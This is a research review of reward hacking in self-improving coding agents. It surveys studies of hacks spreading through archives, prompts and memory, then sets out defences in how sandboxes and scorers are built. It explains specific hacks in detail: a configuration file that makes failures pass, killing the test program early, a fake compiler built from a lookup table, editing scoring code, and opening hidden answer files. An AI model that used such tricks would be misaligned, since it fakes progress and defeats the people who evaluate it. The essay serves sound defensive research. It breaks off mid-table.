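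OpenMLE-Evo, a search system for machine-learning programs described in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), has an explicit crossover step. The system selects two programs, gives the model the code and output of both, and prompts the model to "synthesize the strengths" of the two. It can also add notes on each parent's recent ancestors and siblings, so an idea in the new program may come from a program other than its two parents.

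During training in the same project, some early versions of the model hacked the reward by shuffling the sample submission supplied with a task and submitting it as their answer. The team had another model check for hacks before running any code, and gave detected hacks a negative reward. *Frontis-MA1* doesn't report whether hacks also appeared in the later search, or whether crossover ever combined them.

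Language models can merge legitimate code. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) tested this with programs that each fixed part of a bug. It ignored any test that two or more parents passed, and counted a crossover as successful only if the child kept something unique from every parent. The model combined separate fixes by this standard. Merging two hacks should be no harder technically, provided something leads the model to keep both.

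### How two hacks might combine

A hypothetical scorer gives each test run ten minutes, then reads the result from a file that the agent harness can also write to. In one lineage, an edit makes the harness write "passed" to that file as a placeholder at the start of every run. This doesn't raise the score, because the test program replaces the placeholder with the true result when it finishes, and the scorer replaces it with "failed" if time runs out.

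In another lineage, an edit stops any test run after nine minutes to save time. This edit alone doesn't raise the score either, because the scorer finds no result for a stopped run and counts it as a failure. But in a variant with both edits, a slow run stops early, the placeholder stays in the file, and the scorer counts the run as a pass.

Neither edit alone changes the score, so selection wouldn't favour either one. But crossover could combine them if one parent has the first edit and the other parent has the second. If 10% of the archive has one edit, a different 10% has the other, and the program draws two parents at random, about 2% of crossovers would pair them. Over 80 crossovers, the chance of at least one such pairing is about 80%. The model would still have to copy both edits into the child.

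Some crossover methods would probably miss this pair. *Learning from Research* (2026) splits an agent harness into five modules and tests changes to each one separately. It then predicts the gain from a combination by adding up the separate gains:

predicted gain = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of tasks and gᵢⱼ is the gain on task i from the chosen version of module j. The system tests only the most promising combinations together. Two edits that are useless alone have a predicted gain of zero, so they would rank below any pair with a measurable benefit.

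Two hacks that already work separately would both rank highly, so the system would combine them by design. This seems the more likely danger. In the DGM experiment by Yu and colleagues, for example, three variants each had a different guess about the bug hard-coded. A crossover child could try all three guesses and pass more of the search tasks than any of its parents, without being better at finding bugs.

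No published study appears to report hacks from separate lineages combining in one agent. This is weak evidence that such combinations don't happen, because hardly anyone has looked for them. Wang and colleagues counted several flagged edits in the ancestry of individual agents, but they didn't test whether any of those edits worked together.

The platform in *AgentDiscover* (2026) treats the parents an agent declares as the agent's own claim, and separately logs what the agent retrieved and read. If the same hack appeared in two lineages, this log could show whether the second agent had seen it or had probably invented it independently.

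### Do agents copy cheats that they read?

No experiment on this question has bred agents from an archive. Two recent studies test whether a model that reads someone else's cheat will use it, a step required for hacks to spread through shared prompts.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, began by producing agents that cheat. They trained small open models on documents about how a test program works, and then on hard programming problems with a scorer that had known weaknesses. One agent usually added a configuration file that made failed tests show up as passes. Another usually shut down the test program before it could record a failure.

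They then gave other models some of these agents' passing submissions as reference code for different problems. A new submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak scorer and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often six of the fourteen models hacked after seeing ten references.

| Model | Configuration file | Early shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
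| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like reusable test equipment, while a bare command to quit has no obvious connection to the problem. Most of the open models rarely copied either hack, perhaps partly because they had trouble making the hacks work.

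GPT-5.5 almost never copied the configuration file on its first attempt. But when that attempt failed and it could revise the code using the error messages, it hacked in 24.9% of those cases, with wide variation between runs. A low first-attempt rate can therefore understate how often self-improving agents hack, since their edits usually start from a failed task.

Hacks also spread through plans written in ordinary language, without one agent copying another's code. Llama-3.3-70B hacked on 40.9% of problems when the agent that favoured configuration files planned the work and revised its plans after failures. It never hacked with a clean planner.

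Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used released models and did not train any of them to cheat. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code. There, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

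Marking the cheat as rejected only partly deterred later agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. In another, stating in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The agent may take an accepted cheat as permission, and any working cheat also shows it how to pass. The second explanation probably matters a lot here because no honest solution could pass every test. Copying might be much rarer on tasks that honest code can solve.

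In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so only the idea spread. An audit that searches an archive for copied lines would miss this. A prompt that lists past programs with their scores might have much the same effect as Vaid's record, because a high score also shows that the scorer accepted the program.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model was among the most likely to copy and GPT-5.5 among the least. The tasks and instructions also differed, so these results don't support ranking the companies. But replacing the model that writes an archive's edits could greatly change how easily hacks spread.

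Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure alone evidently isn't always enough to spread a hack.

### When does a copied hack die out?

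Hu and colleagues also tested whether a hack persists after the original cheater leaves, using chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing submissions. Across all tasks, honest solutions tended to dilute the hack, but it persisted in several chains on tasks that the model could solve at most half the time.

Their mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose a small share x of the passing submissions are hacks, and an agent sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is a hack is about kx. If the agent copies a single hack it has seen with probability θ, and solves the task honestly with probability u, the share of hacks among its own passing submissions is about

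x × kθ/u.

The hack spreads from a small share if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five references (k = 5) and a 10% chance of copying (θ = 0.1), kθ/u is 2 when agents solve 25% of tasks honestly (u = 0.25) and about 0.63 when they solve 80%. A hack should therefore become harder to sustain as honest agents improve, unless better agents are also more likely to copy it.

The formula assumes that every passing submission is equally likely to serve as a reference. In an archive that favours high scores, a hack that scores better than honest code would be more likely to serve as one.

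In some chains using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-shutdown hack became more common with each step, and the code comments justifying it became more numerous and persuasive. Descendants in an archive could similarly inherit a better argument for a hack than the variant that invented the hack had.

Another of their experiments resembles crossover. A clean model received four solutions to the same task, one from a cheating agent and three from clean ones, along with whether each had passed, and then wrote a final version. The final version was almost never a hack when at least one clean solution had passed, but several models kept the hack when only the cheating agent's solution had passed.

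This suggests that crossover could remove a hack if the other parent has a working, honest alternative. Choosing the honest version is harder with whole agents, which are scored on many tasks. An honest parent may solve some tasks that the hacked one fakes and still have a lower total score.

Hu and colleagues also tried code review. Asking an agent to check its own code reduced hacking in every model tested, but most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when told that the code had passed its tests.

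### Cheats carried in memory

A record of past cheating can affect later behaviour even if the agent's code is clean. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), three models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while remembering all earlier games. The answer was in a hidden file, and opening it counted as a hack. Models often needed several games to discover this hack, but a model that had hacked once "almost certainly hacks again". Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

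It isn't clear how much of this came from memory. A model that has found the file can use its memory to find it again, but the models and runs that hack once may also be more prone to hacking in general. Roth and colleagues don't report a comparison in which a model lost its memory after the first hack.

Vaid's experiments come closer to separating these effects. When agents kept the whole conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A child that inherits full logs may therefore be more likely to repeat a cheat than one that inherits a summary. But a short note could be enough to pass on a hack that depends on a single fact, such as the location of the answer file.

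## When does selection reduce cheating instead of preserving it?

In 2026, the company Weco AI reported that AIDE², a self-improving system, had produced agents that cheated less than the one it started from, although nobody had told it to reduce hacking. The system spent eight days rewriting the harness of a research agent. On tasks not used for selection, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last.

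*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, describes a design intended to limit hacking by using two scores. An agent sees one score while it works, and the system uses the other to decide whether to keep the agent.

### Two loops and two scores

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code to improve, such as a program that trains a neural network, and a way to measure how good the code is. The agent writes a new version, sees its public score, and repeats this until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then returns one version of its choice.

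The outer loop grades the agent by how well the solutions it returned do on private data:

g = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the private score of the solution to task t. A second agent reads the code and grades of earlier agents and rewrites the best one so far. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to edit next. Otherwise the old one keeps its place.

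Suppose an honest solution gets 0.6 on both the public and private scores, while a hack gets 0.9 on the public score and 0.2 on the private one. An agent that hacks 55% of its tasks then averages 0.765 in public and 0.380 in private. If an edit reduces its hacking to 32%, its public average falls to 0.696 but its private average rises to 0.472. Selection by the private score would accept this edit, while selection by the public score would reject it.

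Selection on a private score reduces cheating only if a hack scores lower than whatever the agent would have done instead. A hack that also works on the private scorer still gives the agent an advantage, and a hack on a task that the agent would have failed anyway may not lower its score.

In the main run, Weco's human-built research agent did the rewriting, using Claude Opus 4.7. All the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash, both during the run and in the hacking test, so a better model can't explain the lower hacking rate.

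The private scores were hidden only from the agents doing the tasks. The rewriting agent saw them and could look through files that the evaluations produced.

### Eight days of rewriting

The second agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

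The rejected rewrites are more informative about hacking. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded ones had beaten the current best agent on the public score but not on the private one. A system that selected by the public score would have accepted some of these, but not all, because each acceptance would have raised the score that the next rewrite had to beat. Some may also have scored well publicly by luck rather than by hacking.

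With 99 attempts and noisy grades, a few of the rewrites may also have been accepted by luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. The table gives the hacking rates and the benchmark results for the first agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent.

| Test | First agent | Agent 47 | Agent 85 | Human-built agent |
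|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests), contest performance | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests), percentile | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code), improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting), gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Hacking rate on GPU kernels | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

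The later agents beat the first one on every benchmark, so much of the improvement seems to be real. The selection tasks didn't include anything like weather forecasting.

### What counted as a hack

The hacking test used KernelBench, in which an agent writes faster versions of kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran by itself on a fixed test input. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a real model, such as the language model GPT-2, and measured how much of the speedup remained.

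Each agent was run three times on each of 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, and the speedups were averaged. A result counted as a hack if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast by itself but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

This definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended, so it also covers a kernel that an agent tuned too narrowly to the test input without meaning to cheat. It might even count good kernels as hacks. Suppose an operation takes 10% of the training time and a new kernel runs it three times as fast. The whole training program then runs only about 7% faster, so this kernel would count as a hack if the researchers timed the whole program.

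All four agents faced the same 38 combinations, so these problems matter less for comparing the agents. But an agent that never speeds up a kernel never hacks by this definition. Srikanth and colleagues don't report how many kernels each agent sped up, so the hacking rate could have fallen partly because the later agents produced fewer apparent speedups. The later agents' better results on the other benchmarks make this less likely.

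### Twenty-one hacks against twelve

With 38 combinations, 55% means 21 hacks and 32% means 12. If we treat these as two independent samples, the usual test gives

z = (21/38 − 12/38) / √(2 × 0.434 × 0.566 / 38) ≈ 2.1,

where 0.434 is the hacking rate of the two agents together. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

The samples aren't independent, because both agents worked on the same combinations. A paired test would use only the n combinations on which only one agent hacked, which gives z = 9/√n. The published rates allow any n from 9 to 33, so z could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0. If the same kernel appears with several training programs, the 38 combinations also provide less evidence than 38 independent ones would.

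The comparison with the human-built agent is much weaker. The human-built agent hacked in 15 combinations and agent 85, the evolved agent, in 12 (z ≈ 0.7). Agent 85 may well cheat less, but this test can't establish that.

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog's summary of Weco's first announcement in July, lists earlier rates of 63% for the first agent, 34% for agent 85 and 42% for the human-built one. These match 24, 13 and 16 hacks out of 38, so the later counts are lower by three, one and one. Srikanth and colleagues don't explain the change. The rate falls from the first agent to agent 85 in both versions, but z would be about 2.5 with the July figures, which shows how much a few borderline cases affect the result.

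A larger problem is that all of these evolved agents come from one lineage. Testing them on more kernels would give more accurate hacking rates, but wouldn't show whether another run would also produce agents that hack less. Weco has the agents from its two other complete runs but reports no hacking rates for them.

### Which edits made the difference?

Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell from their measurements which rewrites reduced the hacking. They suggest that some new safeguards in agent 85 may be responsible, but most of these are poor candidates.

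One safeguard lowers a solution's score the further it is from the median of the top solutions, so that the agent doesn't pick one that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed this rule over the runs on outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent picked. Another safeguard makes the model try again if it writes fewer than 40 characters of code. This would catch an empty answer, but a kernel that is fast in the test and slow in training is normally too long to trigger it. Agent 85 also contains a patch for the scoring script of one selection task, which shouldn't affect the kernel test.

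The best candidate is an instruction in every prompt that asks for code. It reminds the model that a hidden test will score the solution, and tells it to prefer robust approaches that generalise. This was true of the kernel test as well. Weco could check the effect by adding the instruction to the first agent's prompts and repeating the test.

If the instruction was responsible, agents inherited a defence against hacking through the harness, just as they can inherit a hack. Later edits could delete either one. The instruction might also work less well when the model has reason to believe that no private test exists.

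The new search method is another possible explanation. The first agent always builds on the solution with the highest public score, so once a hack takes the lead, nearly all further work goes into that hack. Agent 85 divides its work among five strategies, one of which aims for simple and robust code, but it still seems to return the solution with the highest public score. An honest solution would therefore have to beat the hack's public score, which could happen if the extra exploration finds a kernel that is better in both settings.

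### The repaired scoring script

One task's private scoring script had a bug that made every test case crash if any single one failed. Agent 85's patch prevents this. The rewriting agent called it "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". The patch has little to do with the hacking rate, but it matters because, as Srikanth and colleagues note, AIDE² repaired the evaluation "rather than exploiting" it.

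The repair seems legitimate, but it's poor evidence of honesty, because an agent that cared only about its grade would also have fixed the bug. The bug wiped out the agent's results, so there was nothing obvious to exploit, and fixing it could only help the grade.

The patch also shows that an agent's own code could affect its private score. Hiding the private data from an agent doesn't protect the score if the agent's code can change how the scorer runs. Another edit by the same route could have made failed cases count as passes, and selection on the private score would then have favoured that edit.

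Even an honest patch makes grades harder to compare, because earlier agents were graded with the bug present. Srikanth and colleagues don't give the number of selection tasks or the patch's effect on the grade. If there were 20 tasks and the patch raised the score on one of them from 0 to 0.5, it would add 0.025 to the grade, a third of the run's gain. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of progress than the grade.

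### What happens when the visible score picks the winner

Some of the same researchers had found that searching for longer can make hacking worse. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The measure of hacking was the gap

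Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

On one task, the agent had to write a C compiler. It wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

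The search program, AIDE, chose the fake compiler because it selected by the visible tests. It would have chosen the genuine compiler if it had selected by the hidden tests, on which the genuine compiler scored 43% and the fake 0%. Weco developed the first agent in the AIDE² run from AIDE.

Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote pieces of code that each passed their own test but didn't work together. Some of the gap therefore comes from unfinished work rather than cheating. A C compiler Claude had written under human supervision also had a gap of 14.5 percentage points, mostly because it accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. Nobody had optimised this compiler for *SpecBench*, although about half of the hidden tests came from the public test suite that had guided its development.

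Neither more search nor better visible tests reliably closed the gap. With more search, the worst cases often got worse. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of features in combination, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 on the C compiler.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study appended to *SpecBench*, measured the effect of longer search more directly. It used 43 kernel tasks and three models, and counted a hack whenever a kernel got faster when run alone but not in training. The reported rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study defines this rate in one place as the share of hacked runs, and elsewhere as the share of runs that improved on the visible score minus the share that improved in training. The two can differ, but under either definition the visible score became a worse guide as the search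 went on.

The study also had the model review its own work for signs of hacking. A review after each new best score reduced hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks, but with the same review it rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of contest problems. Reviews at random steps helped on the kernel tasks at a probability of 15% but not at 10% or 20%, which looks more like noise than a dependable effect. These results give some reason to doubt that a single instruction explains the whole fall in AIDE², although a warning in every prompt differs from an occasional review.

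### Can both results be right?

The hacking rates from the two kernel studies aren't directly comparable because the studies define a hack differently. A kernel that is 3 times as fast by itself and 1.2 times as fast in training is a hack by the AIDE² definition but not by the earlier one. A kernel that is 1.01 times as fast by itself and slightly slower in training is a hack only by the earlier definition.

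The two trends are compatible because the studies applied selection differently. In the earlier study, agents improving solutions to a task chose which ones to build on by their visible scores, so more steps gave them more chances to find a hack and build on it. AIDE² compared whole agents by the private scores of their finished solutions. Its agents still chose solutions by the public score and still hacked. Agent 85 did so in about a third of cases.

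Both effects could occur in the same system. In the AIDE² hacking test, every agent had 20 steps per kernel. Agent 85 might hack less than the first agent at 20 steps and still hack more at 100 steps than at 20, so a lower rate in a short test doesn't guarantee a low rate in longer work.

Whether keeping the best candidate helps or hurts seems to depend on how well the score reflects real quality. Autoresearch, a search method in *SpecBench*, also keeps the best candidate so far, but judges it by the visible tests. It produced the largest gap of the three methods tried with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but did better than AIDE with another agent, OpenCode. Always keeping the best result therefore can't explain the difference by itself.

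The most likely explanation is therefore that AIDE² selected by scores its agents couldn't see. The DGM runs by Yu and colleagues fit this too, since they selected on the search tasks and kept variants with guesses about those tasks written into their code. But nobody has compared hacking rates between a run of AIDE² that selects by hidden scores and one that selects by visible scores. The existing studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions as well as in the scores they used for selection.

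### AIDE² is not an open-ended archive

AIDE² always edits the agent with the best grade so far, so a rejected agent never becomes a parent. Selection therefore normally stops a hack that lowers the private grade after one comparison. Ideas from rejected agents may still return, because AIDE² stores those agents and the rewriting agent can read them.

An archive like the DGM's would penalize hacking less. If a hack lowered a variant's hidden score from 0.5 to 0.4, the DGM's formula would reduce the variant's selection weight by 46% but leave it available as a parent. Because the formula gives similar weights to high scores, an agent with AIDE²'s final grade of 0.778 would have only about 7% more weight than one with its starting grade of 0.703, if both had the same number of children. An archive could therefore use hidden scores and still often select agents that hack more as parents.

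The moving midpoint in *Hyperagents* would strengthen the effect. With the midpoint at 0.778 and the same steepness, the better agent would have about 56% more weight.

AIDE² also separates the agent under test from the agent that edits it. In the DGM, each variant edits itself, so a flaw in its editing or reporting can directly affect the next generation. Srikanth and colleagues tried agent 47 as the editing agent in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent did the editing. They report no hacking rates for these runs, so we don't know whether hacking stays low when an evolved agent does the editing.

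Always editing the best agent is risky when the private score is wrong. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search, because every later rewrite starts from the wrongly accepted agent. An archive would still produce new agents from some of the older ones.

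## How should the sandbox and the scorer be built?

A sandbox limits what an agent can do to its host computer and the network. It doesn't protect the score, as node 114 of the DGM showed. Protecting the score requires a separate boundary between the agent and everything that determines its score.

Agents have crossed this boundary in ordinary evaluations too. NIST, the US standards agency, lists cases where models changed tests or scoring code, looked up benchmark answers online, or searched a project's version history for its future state. None of this damages the host computer. NIST judges such cases by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

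### What a variant may write

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can improve an agent harness. One model, the evolver, rewrites the harness over up to 20 rounds. A second, fixed model uses the harness to do search, office and general tasks.

The evolver can read the expected answers, scores and logs for 160 validation tasks, among other things, but it can write only to the harness and a scratch folder. The scoring programs, the code that averages results, the task lists and the round count stay on the host, so an edit to the harness can't overwrite an official score with 1.0.

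This restriction still leaves agents plenty to improve. Yu and colleagues froze "only a minimal interface required by the evaluator" and let their system rewrite the rest of the harness, including its prompts, tools and control flow.

A DGM variant edits code like its own, so that code has to be editable between tests but not during them. Evo-Bench handles this by giving each test run a frozen copy of the harness, a new workspace, and a version of the task without the answer. The workspace doesn't contain the evolver's notes or the hidden tasks, so the harness can't read them during the run.

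### Clean scoring code and protected test data

Huang and colleagues don't report what happens without these controls. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) compared results with and without such controls on three machine-learning tasks. Each agent worked in a folder containing the training program, the evaluation program and the data, and could propose changes to any file.

One defence was to compute the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code, kept outside the folder. The other was to block access to the test data during training. The table shows how often scripted attacks succeeded in 120 runs per condition. The results were identical for both language models.

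| Defence | Changing the evaluation code | Reading test data during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that had no instructions to cheat. These agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of the runs, and the reported metric was often well above the reference one. None of these changes affected the score when clean code computed it, which follows from the design because the score no longer depended on the agent's copy of the code.

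The 50% rate may not apply to current agents. The models were small and old, and any edit to the main evaluation program counted as an attempt. Two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so the rate could mean that one design always edited the file and the other never did.

The protection made these agents' runs 25–31% longer at the median, but added only about 2% to the run of an agent that changed nothing. For a long evolutionary run, this is a modest slowdown to accept for scores that the agents can't rewrite.

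### A fresh environment for scoring

The repair of AIDE²'s private scoring script is a reason to keep a variant's code out of the scorer. It is safer to run the variant in one environment and move only its finished work to another for scoring.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that evolves machine-learning programs. An agent submits a program, and the host evaluates it in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. The agent receives a score but not the correct answers, and the system never uses a score that an agent calculated itself.

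For a coding agent, the host could apply the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project, restore the original tests and run them. A new environment for every variant would also have stopped the file deletions in GenProg from affecting later scores.

### How much feedback to give

An agent can't improve much if it never learns why it failed. But detailed feedback, such as the raw error messages in Yu and colleagues' experiment, also helps it fit the tests.

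One solution is to give detailed feedback on some tasks and little or none on others. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly improve a control program, shows agents full records of the training cases. For each environment, the server hides 16 validation cases and 32 final test cases while the agent is working.

The system in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly more information to the model that rewrites the harness. The model sees the validation score and which numbered tasks its last edit fixed or broke, but never the contents of those tasks. This should make it hard for the model to write task-specific answers into the harness, though it can still keep edits that happen to suit the hidden tasks.

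### Who writes the tool log

In the DGM's hallucination experiment, the variant's own code recorded which tools had run. A host program could do this instead. When the language model requests a tool, the host runs it, records the command and output in a log that the variant can't change, and passes the output back. If the model's output later describes a test run that isn't in the log, the scorer can detect that the run never happened.

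The host should record the commands that actually run, because a variant can rename or combine its tools. It also needs to record them from outside the variant's process. Atinafu and Cohen recorded file access from inside the process and found no attempts by the uninstructed agents to read test data. They acknowledge that this method can miss some reads, so there may have been attempts they didn't detect. They suggest monitoring at the operating-system level.

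A reliable log can confirm that a test ran, but a variant could still write a test that checks nothing and truthfully report that it passed. The score should therefore come from the host's own tests.

Evo-Bench also uses its records to check whether agents obtained benchmark answers. Its agents need web access for the search tasks, so the host scans the output of the web and shell tools for known answers. A trial scores zero if an answer reaches the agent, but a failed attempt to find one carries no penalty. Another model then reads the full logs for signs that an agent tried to get around the scan. Of the nine models that Huang and colleagues tested as evolvers, only MiniMax M3 showed such behaviour. They set the affected trials to zero and recalculated its result, but don't say how many trials were affected.

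### Who adds up the results and picks the winner

If the variant's code calculates the total score, the total can be wrong even when every test result is correct, for example because the code leaves failed tasks out of the average. The host can prevent this by fixing the list of tasks in advance, counting missing results as failures, and storing each score with the exact version of the code that was tested. Such records would also help with the missing items and wrong sources that Wang and colleagues flagged in their audit. Wang and colleagues call for evaluation channels that agents can't tamper with and better tracking of where results come from.

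The agent also shouldn't control how the winner is chosen. Evo-Bench lets the evolver choose which version to submit for the final test, and some evolvers didn't submit their highest-scoring one. Qwen3.6-27B produced a harness that scored 49.7 on the validation tasks but submitted one that scored 45.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 46.5 but submitted a version that scored 42.6. Some of the difference may be luck, but neither evolver retested its best version to find out.

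*VERSE* keeps evaluation and selection fixed, even though the model that rewrites the harness can also change its own prompts, tools and notes. In 15 of 18 runs, the version with the best validation score did at least as well on the test tasks as the last version. In the other three, it was at most 1.6 points worse. A fixed rule seems to produce better agents as well as remove a target for tampering.

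### What held-out tests miss

A scorer that agents can't tamper with may still accept a bad solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. It let the agents read and edit most of the tests but held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

A solution counted as suspicious if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of the fourteen suspicious solutions, seven were reward hacks, three were rules of thumb that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other rule-of-thumb solutions, all from Claude Code, passed even the hidden tests because the tests covered the problem poorly.

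Gabor and colleagues had more success with a language model as a judge. They gave GPT-5 the problem and the agent's final code and asked whether the solution was legitimate. On unambiguous problems, the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. They conclude that hidden tests add little to a judge like this.

The evidence for the judge is thin, though. Gabor and colleagues had only 12 examples of hacking to test it on, and their published percentages imply that about four were on unambiguous problems. People reviewed only the solutions that at least one method had flagged, plus a few others as spot checks, so a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as honest. On ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some correct answers, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, although most of these cases were debatable.

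Contest solutions are also much shorter than an agent harness, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges less reliable on larger codebases. A judge is therefore most useful alongside hidden tests. If its verdict counts toward the score, variants may also evolve to sway the verdict.

### Shortcuts that hidden tasks share

Hidden tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the visible ones, so a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark works on both. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of questions about US Treasury documents, where a table follows 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as millions of dollars. A harness could learn to look for units just above tables, which would help with new questions but fail with documents in another format.

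The researchers tested for such shortcuts by changing the format while leaving the tasks and answers alone. On 21 hidden programming tasks, a harness from a method called HarnessEvolve had scored 8.57 points higher than the original harness. That gain fell to 3.81 points when they changed the layout of the bug reports and the order of fields in the tool output. A harness from their own method, which had evolved under such changes, kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain.

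These numbers are rough because there were so few tasks. They are consistent with five attempts per task, in which case HarnessEvolve's advantage fell from nine extra successes in 105 attempts to four. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found a related problem in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The gains on hidden tasks were nearly as large as on visible ones, but some came from benchmark-specific knowledge that a stronger model had written into the harness.

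### Hacks that need no file access

AlphaEvolve can't modify the function that evaluates its programs, yet reward hacks were common when 11 mathematicians used it for more than 2,300 experiments. The list with a redefined "length", for example, came from a program that had no access to the scorer's files. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that one user often "thought it was doing well" when AlphaEvolve was cheating.

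The scorer presumably relied on an object that the program had created. It could avoid this hack by accepting only plain numbers and text, then building and measuring the list itself. But many other hacks exploit a gap between what the user wants and what the function rewards, and better file permissions don't close that gap.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, describes two gaps in scoring. If the score adds up several goals, the search may improve only the easiest one. If breaking a rule only lowers the score, the search may still select programs that break it.

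Suppose the score is

score = value − w × violations.

With a penalty of w = 2 per violation, a solution with a value of 100 and 10 violations scores 80 and ranks above a valid solution with a value of 70. With w = 4, it scores 60 and ranks below the valid solution, but a solution with a value of 120 and 10 violations would still score 80 and rank above it. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, telling the model that solutions that break the rule are invalid regardless of score. Having the scorer reject these solutions would be safer, provided it can detect every violation.

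But outright rejection can leave the search with little guidance. The scorer for one mathematician's problem gave AlphaEvolve no credit for getting closer to a better answer, so the search had no way to favor promising ideas. The team suggested partial credit with a high penalty for incomplete solutions. Partial credit helps the search but also creates more ways to score well without solving the problem, so it makes sense to give partial credit during the search and require a complete, valid solution at the end.

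The AlphaEvolve interface lets users test an experiment with little compute before they start a run that may last for days. During this test, another model checks the setup for known types of reward hack. The check caught common mistakes, but new hacks still appeared during the runs, and users often had to stop, correct the objective and start again.

Google Cloud also recommends keeping the scoring logic in a file the model can't see, checking that a program gives the same output when run twice on the same input, and looking for suspiciously short running times. It advises using fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable. A program can become tuned to those seeds, so the guide's advice to test the winners on new data also matters.

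### Why hidden tests wear out

A hidden test set becomes less informative each time somebody uses it to choose between variants. Suppose every variant has a 50% chance of solving each task, so none is better than any other. With m tasks, the standard deviation of a variant's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / m),

or 5 percentage points for 100 tasks. The table shows the average score of the luckiest variant.

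| Number of equal variants | Best score on 100 tasks | Best score on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
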